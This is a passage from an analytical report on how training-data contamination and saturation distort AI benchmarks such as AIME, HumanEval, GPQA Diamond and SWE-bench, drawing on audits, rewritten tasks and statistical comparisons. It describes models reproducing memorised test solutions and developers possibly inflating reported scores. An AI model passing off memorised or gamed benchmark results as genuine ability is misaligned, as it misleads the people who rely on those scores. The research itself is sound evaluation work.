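The AIME 2024 problems had been public for longer, so memorisation may have mattered more for those scores. Scores rose by about 70 points, from GPT-4o's 9.3% to R1's 79.8%. If the excess that Balunovic and colleagues found amounts to 10 to 20 points for R1, and GPT-4o had no such advantage, memorisation accounts for 14% to 28% of the rise. The share can be much larger for individual models such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could produce most of its correct answers without seeing the whole question.

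These estimates cover only memorisation of the test problems and their near-copies. Training on decades of older contest problems probably contributed far more to the rise in scores, but a model that uses what it learned from them to solve a new problem is showing the ability the AIME is meant to measure.

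## Evidence from HumanEval and GPQA

AIME gets new problems every year, but HumanEval and GPQA still use their original questions, so researchers can't compare a model's scores on old and new versions of either test. Instead, they have searched training data for copies of the questions and written altered or new tasks of the same kind, mostly for programming.

### Copies of HumanEval in training data

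OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for HumanEval problems. It removed the spaces and symbols from each problem, picked three 50-character strings at random and counted the problem as contaminated if any of them appeared in the data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that 25% of HumanEval was contaminated. GPT-4 solved 67.0% of all the problems and 65.58% of the uncontaminated ones, so by this measure contamination added only 1.4 points.

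By these figures, GPT-4 solved about 71% of the 41 overlapping problems, nearly 6 points above its rate on the rest. With so few problems, that difference has a standard error of about 8 points, so it is compatible with no effect or a fairly large one.

OpenAI acknowledges that its search can miss copies with small changes. If many of the "clean" problems were also in the training data, OpenAI was comparing two contaminated groups, and the scores would look similar however much memorisation helped. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) reports that a GitHub search for each HumanEval prompt returned at least 43 hits, with a median of 99. GPT-4's training data was older than this search and probably contained fewer copies.

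Matton and colleagues also gave an unnamed commercial model parts of HumanEval prompts that were too vague to specify a task. It still produced HumanEval's exact solutions.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, compared HumanEval's reference solutions with code in the Pile and the Stack, two widely used open collections of training text. They measured how many characters differed and also used a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names. The Pile contained perfect matches for 12.2% of the solutions and the Stack for 18.9%, even though the Stack's creators had tried to remove HumanEval.

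A perfect match does not always mean that someone copied the test. In one case from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, the detector gave a perfect score to a program that counts numbers that are zero or negative, although the task was to count positive ones. Many HumanEval solutions are so short that programmers could have written the same code independently.

Models did much better on the problems with matches. StarCoderBase, which was trained on the Stack, solved 64.5% of the 31 HumanEval problems with a match there and 22.6% of the others. But simple functions are easier to write and more likely to appear in any large collection of code, which could explain the difference without memorisation.

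On MBPP, Riddell and colleagues could largely rule out the possibility that the problems with solutions in the training data were simply easier. The Stack contained solutions to 104 of the 500 problems, and only two of those also matched in the Pile. StarCoderBase, which was trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile, solved only 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of all 500.

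HumanEval does not allow such a clear comparison, because 16 of the 20 problems with matches in the Pile also had matches in the Stack, but the published percentages allow a rough estimate. StarCoderBase solved 20 of the 31 problems with matches in the Stack and 16 of the 20 with matches in the Pile. It must therefore have solved at least 12 of the 16 problems with matches in both, and between four and eight of the 15 with matches only in the Stack, or 27% to 53%. That is more than the 22.6% it solved of the problems without a match, but much of the original gap came from problems whose solutions were common enough to appear in both datasets.

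Removing the matched problems lowered the scores of all three models that Riddell and colleagues compared but did not change their order.

### Training on rephrased problems

Searches like these find copies but don't measure how much those copies could raise a score. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, measured this by training CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, on disguised versions of HumanEval. They changed the style, names and implementation of the Python programs, or translated them into other programming languages.

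| Training material | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No added copies | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Translations into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Translations into five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| Rephrased Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| The test itself | 100% | 100% |

A model with 13 billion parameters could overtake GPT-4, which scored 67.0%, by training on altered versions of the test answers. This is a worst case, because the researchers trained the model directly on material that covered every problem. In ordinary training, a few copies of the problems are mixed with billions of other words.

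Yang and colleagues also looked for such disguised copies in real training data. They used embeddings to find the texts most similar to test problems, then had GPT-4 judge whether each was a version of one. Samples of two large open collections contained versions of 8% to 18% of HumanEval problems. CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, contained versions of 12.8%. Developers who use model-written data can therefore train on test problems without using the test itself.

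A more recent paper, *CoEval* (2026), separates memorisation from learning. It trained a small model (0.5 billion parameters) on 200 public science questions until the model answered all of them correctly, then tested it on 100 new ones. The model's score rose from 62.5% to 100% on the training questions and from 53% to 74% on the new ones. More than half of the 37.5-point gain therefore carried over to new questions, although some of that may have come from learning the answer format.

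### New and rewritten programming tasks

If HumanEval scores came mostly from memory, models should do badly on new problems of the same kind. Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere asked experienced programmers to write 161 new Python problems, a set they call LBPP. All the models they tested scored lower on LBPP than on HumanEval.

| Model | HumanEval | LBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75% | 37% |
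| GPT-4 | 82% | 53% |
| Mistral Large | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 64% |

The drops are weak evidence of memorisation because LBPP is harder by design. Its writers had to produce problems that a strong Cohere model could not solve. Changes in model rankings are more informative, since harder problems need not favour one model over another. Mistral Large led GPT-4o by 2 points on HumanEval but trailed it by 13 on LBPP, more than twice the standard error of that difference. Most other changes in rank were small enough to be due to chance.

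LBPP also provides good evidence that models really improved. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, scores rose by 15 points on HumanEval and 26 points on LBPP. Memorised HumanEval solutions cannot explain the larger gain on LBPP, which was not public when OpenAI trained either model.

Training data can also raise HumanEval scores without improving results on harder problems. When Matton and colleagues added a popular set of synthetic programming exercises to a Cohere model's training data, its score rose by 9% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP but did not change on the harder LBPP. Many of the exercises closely resemble HumanEval problems. The gains may come from memorisation or from practice on easy tasks, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

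Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, stayed closer to the original test by having GPT-4 rewrite HumanEval problems in several ways. They checked the rewritten problems by hand and tested 51 models. Scores fell by 39.4% of their original value on average, but the drop varied widely between types of rewrite. Combining two problems into one cut scores by 78.1%, and adding requirements cut them by 58.7%. Both changes make a task harder, so a model that had memorised nothing would also do worse.

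Small edits are a better test of memorisation. One HumanEval task is to count the vowels in a string, and in the edited version only lowercase vowels count. The edited task is about as hard, but a memorised solution to the original is now wrong. Scores on 100 problems edited in this way were 24.0% lower than on the originals. Some models may have reproduced memorised solutions, though a model can also misread an unusual requirement in a familiar-looking task.

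Changing only the wording had much less effect. Models trained to follow instructions lost 3.4% of their score with longer descriptions and 4.0% with shorter ones, while models without that training improved slightly. This suggests that few correct answers depended on the exact text of the question. The models may still have memorised solutions, because the experiment with rephrased copies showed that a model can recognise a familiar task in new words.

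Rankings also changed, though not necessarily because of memorisation. WizardCoder 1.1 scored 73.8% on HumanEval and Phind-CodeLlama 70.7%, but on the problems with added requirements they scored 48% and 22%. Xia and colleagues point out that WizardCoder's developers had trained it on problems made harder in a similar way, which is enough to explain its lead.

### Problems sorted by date

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied the method used for AIME to programming. It collected 511 problems from three contest websites, dated between May 2023 and May 2024, and compared models' scores on older and newer problems.

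A DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems published in May 2023, but almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek's models came out. GPT-4o scored lower on LeetCode problems published after its stated cutoff, and Codestral's score fell from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones.

Harder problems are an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well throughout the period. Its training data ended in April 2023, before the first problem appeared, so it should not have included any of the problems. Results on AtCoder, another contest site, were also fairly stable for all models. DeepSeek's training data therefore probably included LeetCode problems in particular.

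These drops were on contest problems, not HumanEval. To link the two, Jain and colleagues compared models' scores on easy LiveCodeBench problems with their scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more unit tests. The correlation was only 0.72, and the models formed two groups. Commercial models and open models without further fine-tuning did about equally well on both tests, while many fine-tuned open models did well only on HumanEval+.

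DeepSeek's smallest fine-tuned model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy contest problems. CodeQwen and a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters beat Claude 3 Sonnet on HumanEval+ but trailed it by more than 20 points on the contest problems. Jain and colleagues suspect that such models are overfitted to HumanEval. Fine-tuning on many short, self-contained exercises would produce the same pattern without any leaked problems. The comparison therefore shows that these HumanEval scores exaggerate general programming ability, but it does not identify the cause.

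*DSEffi-Bench* (2026) is the newest comparison of scores on older and newer questions. It includes models from 2026 but can show little about memorisation. It contains 1,000 data science tasks based on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, of which 96 appeared after June 2024. GPT-5.4 scored 67.6% on the older tasks and 60.4% on the newer ones, a drop of only about 1.4 standard errors. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 differed by one point or less. GPT-5.4's training data probably extends well beyond June 2024, so it may have seen the newer questions too.

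### OpenAI's withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

By then, developers had mostly moved from HumanEval to tests that require changes to real software. In SWE-bench, a model receives a bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project and must edit the code. A program then runs unit tests that the model cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure in model announcements.

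OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. The highest score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task.

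They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct solutions. For example, one test needed a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out. One task describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

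These percentages apply only to tasks that o3 found difficult. They amount to about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model that solved only the sound tasks, and all of them, would score about 84%. The record of 80.9% was already close to that ceiling.

A model that remembers the original fix can pass tests that unfairly require details missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2. It had evidently learned about the change in training, perhaps from the release notes.

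OpenAI then looked for the same kind of memorisation in GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It had GPT-5 question each model about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's description, its tests and the original fix, and could change its approach after each reply. Another model judged how much new, task-specific information the replies contained. For strong cases, a further check confirmed that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

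All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 named the right class and method and wrote the exact condition the fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, along with the four lines of code beneath it. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash supplied details of the task's description and the fix, including the correct line numbers.

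OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could reproduce, so these examples show that contamination exists but not how much it raised scores. They also do not prove that the models had seen SWE-bench itself, because the repairs are part of the public history of Django and other popular projects, which any model developer would want in its training data. Seeing the repairs in either source would help a model on the test.

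OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

A score of 80.3% is suspiciously high. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the main fault was that the tests were too lenient, which would not stop a good solution from passing. The other 24.7% had faults that should usually make a correct solution fail, so an ideal solver would score about 75%. The model must therefore have passed some of those tasks. It may have memorised the original code or inferred the missing requirements from the rest of the project, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

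Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no ranking deserves trust without published audits, including leak checks and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. A second score would have helped here by showing how much of a model's result came from broken tasks.

### GPQA questions in public

There is much less direct evidence of contamination for GPQA than for HumanEval. The searches of the Pile, the Stack and GitHub were for programming problems, and GPQA has no equivalent of LiveCodeBench's dated series of new questions.

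In *Dataset Card for GPQA*, Rein, Hou and colleagues, who created the benchmark, ask users not to publish examples online in text or images, to keep them out of training data. This is only a request, and the licence lets anyone share the material if they give credit. A copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes the Diamond questions as an ordinary data file.

Even evaluators have not followed the request. Inspect Evals and Vals AI both print the same physics question, with all four options, on their public pages. If it is one of the 198 Diamond questions, memorising it would add at most about half a percentage point to a model's score, but the example shows how easily questions become public. Questions can also leak less visibly, because anyone who tests a commercial model sends them to its developer. Matton and colleagues warn that these questions can end up in later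 training data.

Contamination is plausible because the questions are available, but this does not show that any particular model trained on them or scored higher as a result. Deliberately leaking the questions can raise GPQA scores, as the earlier fine-tuning experiment with three copies of each question showed.

### Changing GPQA's questions and options

The simplest test for memorised answers is to reorder the options. If a model has learned that the answer to a question is C, it should fail when the correct option moves to A. The question that Vals AI and Inspect Evals both published appears in three different orders on their pages, so a memorised letter would be of little use. A model that remembers the text of the right answer would still find it in any position, so an unchanged score rules out only memorisation of the letter.

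Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options, and the resulting drop in scores measures how much models gain from seeing the options, not how much they have memorised. A model that had memorised the official answers should have lost fewer points than one that relied on ruling out wrong options.

Rewriting GPQA questions is the method most similar to the HumanEval experiments. *VeRA* created new variants of GPQA Diamond questions, and models' average scores on the variants and the originals were almost equal. If models had widely memorised specific answers, they should have scored higher on the originals. However, *VeRA* used language models to validate the new answers, which may have favoured variants that such models can answer easily.

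Another method is to hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to supply it. The exact wording of a wrong answer is hard to work out from the question, so a correct guess suggests that the model has seen the test. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applies this method to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using multiple-choice tests other than GPQA. All three models guessed the hidden option much more often on three older tests than on newly written questions.

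The models sometimes succeeded on the new questions too, probably because the options followed a pattern. Older tests may have more predictable options, which would weaken the evidence for contamination. The same problem would arise on GPQA. In the published physics question, the options differ only in their power of ten, so a model could easily guess a missing option without having seen it.

### Developers' GPQA scores and Epoch AI's results

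Developers could also inflate a GPQA score without contamination, for instance by taking the most common of many answers and presenting it as a single attempt. Epoch AI compared reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs for eight models released up to 2025, each from a different developer. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest were for Llama 4 Maverick, whose reported score was 2.8 points higher than Epoch AI's, and Mistral Large, whose reported score was 2.7 points lower and came from another tester.

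The seven scores that developers reported themselves were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's test could easily miss a difference that small in a single model, because it requires a gap of roughly 4 to 6 points. The test's standard errors are about as large as the choice of 198 questions alone would produce. The developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so much of that variation should cancel out, and a question-by-question comparison could detect smaller differences.

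The comparison also leaves out the 10-point gap Epoch AI found for an earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it includes only the best model Epoch AI had tested from each developer. The comparison is still good evidence that developers do not routinely exaggerate their GPQA results. It is not evidence for or against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the answers would score just as well in Epoch AI's tests as in its developer's.

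### Why the case is stronger for HumanEval

Researchers have found HumanEval problems and their solutions in training data, and some models can reproduce them. ERNIE, the Baidu model discussed earlier, wrote out nearly the whole test. Small edits to the problems also lower scores, as we would expect if models rely partly on memorised solutions. I would treat any HumanEval score from a recent model as contaminated unless its developer shows otherwise.

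Contamination matters more for some models than for others. The strongest signs of inflated scores come from small, fine-tuned open models, which did well on HumanEval and badly on other programming tasks. The leading commercial models of 2024 also made large gains on problems that could not have been in their training data, so most of their improvement was real.

There are good reasons to expect that GPQA questions have leaked, but there is no comparable measurement of how many leaked or how much they raised frontier models' scores. The equal averages in *VeRA* are evidence against a large effect, but a small one would be enough to change the order of models that differ by only two or three questions.

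## How separation between models shrinks with time

The leading models on GPQA Diamond now differ by two or three questions, but the leader used to be far ahead. Sorting the models on Vals AI's final list by release date shows which ones would have led at earlier dates. The table compares the first- and fifth-ranked models at three dates, with unpaired standard errors based on 198 questions.

| Date | First | Fifth | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
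|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | o1, 73.2% | GPT-4o (November 2024), 53.8% | 19.4 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Late November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 91.7% | GPT-5, 85.6% | 6.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 95.5% | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 93.9% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

In 20 months the gap between the first model and the fifth shrank to about a thirteenth of its original size, while its standard error only halved. The gap was clear at the end of 2024, borderline a year later, and too small for the test to detect by September 2026.

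The large gap at the start was mostly due to o1, which was new that month and was the only model then on the list that reasoned at length before answering. Without o1, the gap between first and fifth would have been 8.6 points, or 1.7 standard errors, which is too small to distinguish from chance. GPQA Diamond was therefore close to stagnation just before o1 arrived. o1's new training method restored the separation, and other developers then caught up. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview briefly widened the gap again, to about 7 points.

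The gap between models' scores can shrink without the models becoming more alike. At the end of 2024, the leader missed 53 questions and the fifth-ranked model missed about 92, or 1.7 times as many. In November 2025, the leader missed about 17 and the fifth-ranked model about 29, again 1.7 times as many. The gap fell from 19 points to 6 only because the models in both positions made far fewer mistakes.

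By September 2026 the leader on GPQA Diamond missed nine questions and the fifth-ranked model twelve, a ratio of 1.3. The models may have converged, or wrong answer keys may be hiding a larger gap. If seven keys are wrong and both models miss all seven, they made only two and five real mistakes, and the ratio is 2.5. With so few mistakes left, GPQA Diamond cannot show whether the models have converged.

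Better evidence for real convergence comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts and vote for the better one. Arena has no answer key and no maximum score. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the top models of the four leading companies were 22 points apart in March 2026, while the top four had been about 97 points apart a year earlier. Arena's ratings resemble those in chess, where a lead of d points corresponds to an expected share of wins of

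$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

On that scale, the leader would have beaten the fourth model in 64% of comparisons in the earlier year and in 53% in the later one. Some of this narrowing may be due to developers adapting their models to Arena, a concern that Stanford HAI also raises. Even so, the leading models have probably become more alike, and the ceiling on GPQA makes them look closer than they are.

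### A study of 60 benchmarks

GPQA is only one test. Akhtar and colleagues looked for general patterns by comparing 60 benchmarks, including GPQA, HumanEval and the 2025 AIME.

The researchers began with 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba published with their models between January 2022 and November 2025. These reports mentioned 190 benchmarks, and a search of highly cited papers added only two more. From these, they kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation, a clear scoring method and reasonably current results for several models. Benchmarks from the developers' reports also had to appear in at least five of them. The researchers then added some tests to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English.

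A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, number of questions, answer format and known faults. One person annotated each benchmark and another reviewed the result. The study then tested six hypotheses about which benchmarks saturate faster.

| Expected to saturate faster | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 52 public, 8 private | No meaningful difference |
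| English-only tests | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | Higher rate, but the English tests are older |
| Tests that people did not write | 24 by experts, 18 by crowd workers, 13 partly automated, 5 synthetic | Expert-written tests did better at similar ages |
| Closed-ended answer formats | 28 closed-ended, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests | All 60 | Small rise with age, no clear effect of popularity |
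| Tests built from templates | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference |

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. The share with high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 in the youngest group to 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest.

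Benchmarks with documented faults, such as leaked questions or wrong answers, were more saturated, but they were also older, at 51.5 months on average compared with 30.9 for the rest. Researchers have had more time to find faults in older tests, so the study could not establish whether the faults contributed to saturation.

### How strong is the evidence that age matters?

The rise in the share of saturated benchmarks with age is not statistically significant, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge. The published percentages are consistent with 9 saturated benchmarks out of 21 in the youngest group and 12 out of 22 in the oldest. The 12-point difference has a standard error of about 15 points, and it would almost disappear if two more of the 21 youngest benchmarks were saturated. If the true difference is 12 points, a study would need about 280 benchmarks in each group to have an 80% chance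 of detecting it.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in model evaluation, describes the trend as suggestive rather than as evidence of a law of benchmark ageing. That description is fairer than the one in the original paper's introduction, which lists age among the factors that "strongly predict" saturation.

The stronger claim rests on a statistical model that includes many properties at once. Age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects, and the model accounted for 88% of the variation in the index. But that close fit may be partly due to chance, because the model included many properties and only 60 benchmarks. The number of questions was also bound to help predict the index, because it is part of the index's formula.

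After adjusting for age, Akhtar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between a benchmark's citations and its saturation, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12). They conclude that popularity does not explain saturation. They hold popularity to a stricter standard than age, since the simple age trend isn't significant either. A sample of 60 could miss a moderate effect of either one.

The study is also limited because it compares benchmarks of different ages at one time and does not follow any of them over the years. A benchmark from 2018 was designed to challenge the models of that year, so it was probably easier from the start than one released in 2025. Older benchmarks could therefore be more saturated even if years of use had no effect.

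The selection of benchmarks may also hide some of the effect of age. People tend to stop updating the results for a test once it is saturated, and the study left out tests without current results. The old tests that remain could be the ones that resisted saturation unusually well.

In the paper, Akhtar and colleagues concede most of this. They write that their data do not identify what causes saturation, that public results are often incomplete, and that future work should follow benchmarks continuously. They still favour the explanation that developers repeatedly tune their models to the same tests. In their conference slides, however, they state outright that cumulative exposure drives convergence.

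The GPQA series used the same questions and the same tester throughout, so it avoids the problem of comparing different tests. It shows that the separation between models on one test can collapse within two years. But it doesn't isolate the effect of exposure to the questions, because the models also improved greatly in that time.

### What the saturation index builds in

Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests because, in their survey of 60 benchmarks, larger tests were less saturated. Some of that relationship follows directly from their formula. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 87%, the saturation index is 0.94 for a test with 200 questions, 0.82 for one with 2,000 and 0.53 for one with 20,000. The same scores go from "very high" saturation to "moderate". The advice is sound, but the standard error formula is enough to justify it without the survey.

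The study's default setting, which counts GPQA Diamond's 198 questions as only 14, distorts larger tests even more. It divides the number of standard errors between two models by the fourth root of the number of questions, a factor of 7.1 for Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows the five examples that the study describes in detail and adds the result for each when every question counts. LiveBench is a regularly updated mix of tasks, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

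| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Saturation index | Gap in standard errors, default | Gap in standard errors, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 8.7 |

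LiveCodeBench is one of the 29 benchmarks classed as highly saturated, but its scores still separate the first- and fifth-ranked models by 2.9 standard errors when the calculation includes all the questions.

The default setting causes the opposite problem for Humanity's Last Exam. Akhtar and colleagues say that this benchmark still separates models well, which is clearly right if all 2,500 questions count. But with their default, the gap between its first and fifth models is only 1.2 standard errors, below the 1.96 they require before calling two models different. By that rule, none of the five benchmarks can separate its first model from its fifth.

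They reply to such objections that the five labels are not strict thresholds and that the benchmarks keep largely the same order under other settings. But the headline figure of 29 out of 60 and the percentages for young and old tests depend entirely on where the threshold lies, so the objections still apply to them.

The index also does not measure how far scores are from the true ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, yet LiveBench still has the label "very high saturation". Scores on some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have plenty of room to improve.

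The underlying data may also contain mistakes. An example row in the paper lists GPQA Diamond as having 564 questions instead of 198. The scores in the same appendix run from 87.7% for the best model to 82.9% for the fifth, which gives an index of 0.80 with 564 questions and 0.88 with 198. Both values count as high, so this error would not change the total. But neither a second reviewer nor a final consistency check caught it, so there could be others.

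### Private and expert-written tests

The finding that private tests saturate as much as public ones contradicts a common assumption, but it rests on very few private tests. The paper gives their number as eight in one place and four in another. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, the difference in saturation rates between public and private tests would have to be about 37 percentage points to be statistically significant with eight private tests, and about 51 with four. The study could therefore easily have missed a large benefit from keeping tests private.

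Anka Reuel and Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote the study, also wrote *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* with Truong, Wang and colleagues. That paper recommends keeping test questions private and documenting the design publicly. This is compatible with the study's position, which concerns a different problem. Secrecy can stop a model from memorising the answers, but the best models can still learn to solve the problems.

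The evidence that expert-written questions slow saturation is somewhat better. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues mention two that have lasted well, ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). They state the finding more firmly in the abstract than in the results section. There, because crowdsourced tests are older on average, they write only that expert design "may" help.

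Experts wrote GPQA, HumanEval and the AIME, and models reached the ceiling on all three, so having experts write the questions may delay saturation but does not prevent it. Experts tend to write harder questions, and that difficulty may matter more than who wrote them.

Fully synthetic tests had low saturation, but there were only five, all recent, so it is too early to say how long they will last.

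### Does a closed-ended format speed up saturation?

Akhtar and colleagues compared 28 closed-ended and 31 open-ended benchmarks, but their comparison does not directly answer this question because they define "closed-ended" more narrowly than this report does. They count a benchmark as closed-ended if the model chooses from given options and as open-ended if it writes its own answer. They count MATH-500 as free-form, although a program can check its answers against a key. By the same rule, AIME and HumanEval would count as open-ended.

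The study therefore mostly compares multiple-choice tests with tests that require a written answer, many of which are also easy to grade automatically. It found no meaningful difference in saturation rates between the two groups, which were of similar age. However, the groups are so small that a difference would have to be about 26 percentage points to be statistically significant. The result rules out a very large disadvantage for multiple choice, but not a moderate one.

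Tests without fixed questions and answers can also become worse at separating models, as the narrowing gap on Arena shows. In cybersecurity, tests often ask a model to break into a simulated system. David Slater, who co-founded a company that sells AI security testing, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that public benchmarks were "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. Slater has a commercial interest in this claim, and his company's agents had extra training and help from human experts.

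Being closed-ended probably speeds up saturation somewhat, but how hard the questions are for current models seems to matter more. A fixed set of questions has a maximum score, which Arena does not, and developers can use automatic grading to train models on similar problems. But automatic grading is also possible for many open-ended tasks, such as repairing software, where scores on SWE-Bench Pro also rose quickly. Humanity's Last Exam has fixed answers and still had one of the lower indices.

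### How long benchmarks last

Researchers studied benchmark lifetimes before language models dominated the field. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Ott and colleagues, which found that saturation was common across AI benchmarks. Scores on popular tests often rose quickly after release and then levelled off. Ott and colleagues did not analyse the causes of saturation or set a numerical criterion for it, so their results cannot be compared directly with the figure of 29 out of 60.

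Stanford HAI suggests that benchmark lifetimes are now much shorter, but its report is inconsistent about how short. The chapter's highlights say that tests meant to be challenging for years saturate in months, while the chapter itself says that harder tests often remain useful for only a few years. The highlights also cite a gain of 30 points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam as evidence of rapid progress. That gain does not show saturation, since the leading models' scores on that test were still well apart in the 60-benchmark study.

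Short benchmark lifetimes are not new. Truong and colleagues note that GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, saturated within a year of its launch. GPQA, from November 2023, lasted about two and a half years before Epoch AI called it clearly saturated. Artificial Analysis dropped the 2025 AIME after eleven months, but o3-mini, released before the test, could already solve most of the problems. These few cases do not show a steady trend towards shorter lifetimes.

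How long a benchmark lasts also depends on what counts as its end. Stanford HAI compares the best model each year with a human baseline. By that standard, GPQA Diamond reached its end within a year of its release, because OpenAI reported in September 2024 that o1 had surpassed experts with PhDs. Yet at the end of 2024, the test separated the first model from the fifth better than it did at either later date in the table above.

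Separation can also disappear long before scores approach 100%. In tests of tax, mortgage, finance and legal work, Stanford HAI found scores between 60% and 90%, and as few as 3 points separated the top 15 models. Unless many of the answer keys are wrong, the lower-scoring tests are probably stagnant.

Models with similar scores on a saturated test may still differ on other measures. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* examines CORE-Bench, a test for AI agents, after its accuracy scores had saturated. It argues that evaluators should also compare agents' efficiency, reliability and performance on unfamiliar tasks before retiring a test. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Gemini 3.7 Flash used about half as many tokens per question as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and took 9 seconds instead of 66, according to Vals AI. For many users, these differences matter more than the three-question gap between the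 models' scores.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to follow progress for longer than one test allows. If two models never took the same test, they can still be compared through other models that took both of their tests. Epoch AI calls the method an early attempt. The index still needs some tests that the newest models have not saturated.

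## What fresh, private and harder questions change

Test makers can write new questions, choose harder ones, keep the questions secret or combine the results of many tests. None of these changes is enough on its own, because memorisation, scores near the ceiling and noise are separate problems, and reducing one often makes another worse.

### Fresh questions

MathArena runs models on a contest within days of its release, before the problems can enter training data. This removes most leakage, although some new problems can still be near-copies of older ones. It does not keep scores from approaching the maximum, because the AIME is written for high-school students and its difficulty stays roughly constant while models improve. The best models nearly mastered the 2025 exams and did almost as well on the 2026 ones.

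New questions are also soon older than the latest models, so MathArena needs a steady supply. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, MathArena adds Project Euler problems every week and builds new versions of its research-paper tests every month.

Frequently replacing questions makes the results noisier. ArXivMath has 103 questions from four months, or about 26 a month. For a model that solves 74% of them, the standard error is 4.3 points on the whole set but 8.6 points on a single month's questions. A lower score the next month could also mean that the questions were harder, so testers have to run some of the same models on both months' questions.

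### Problems that models fail

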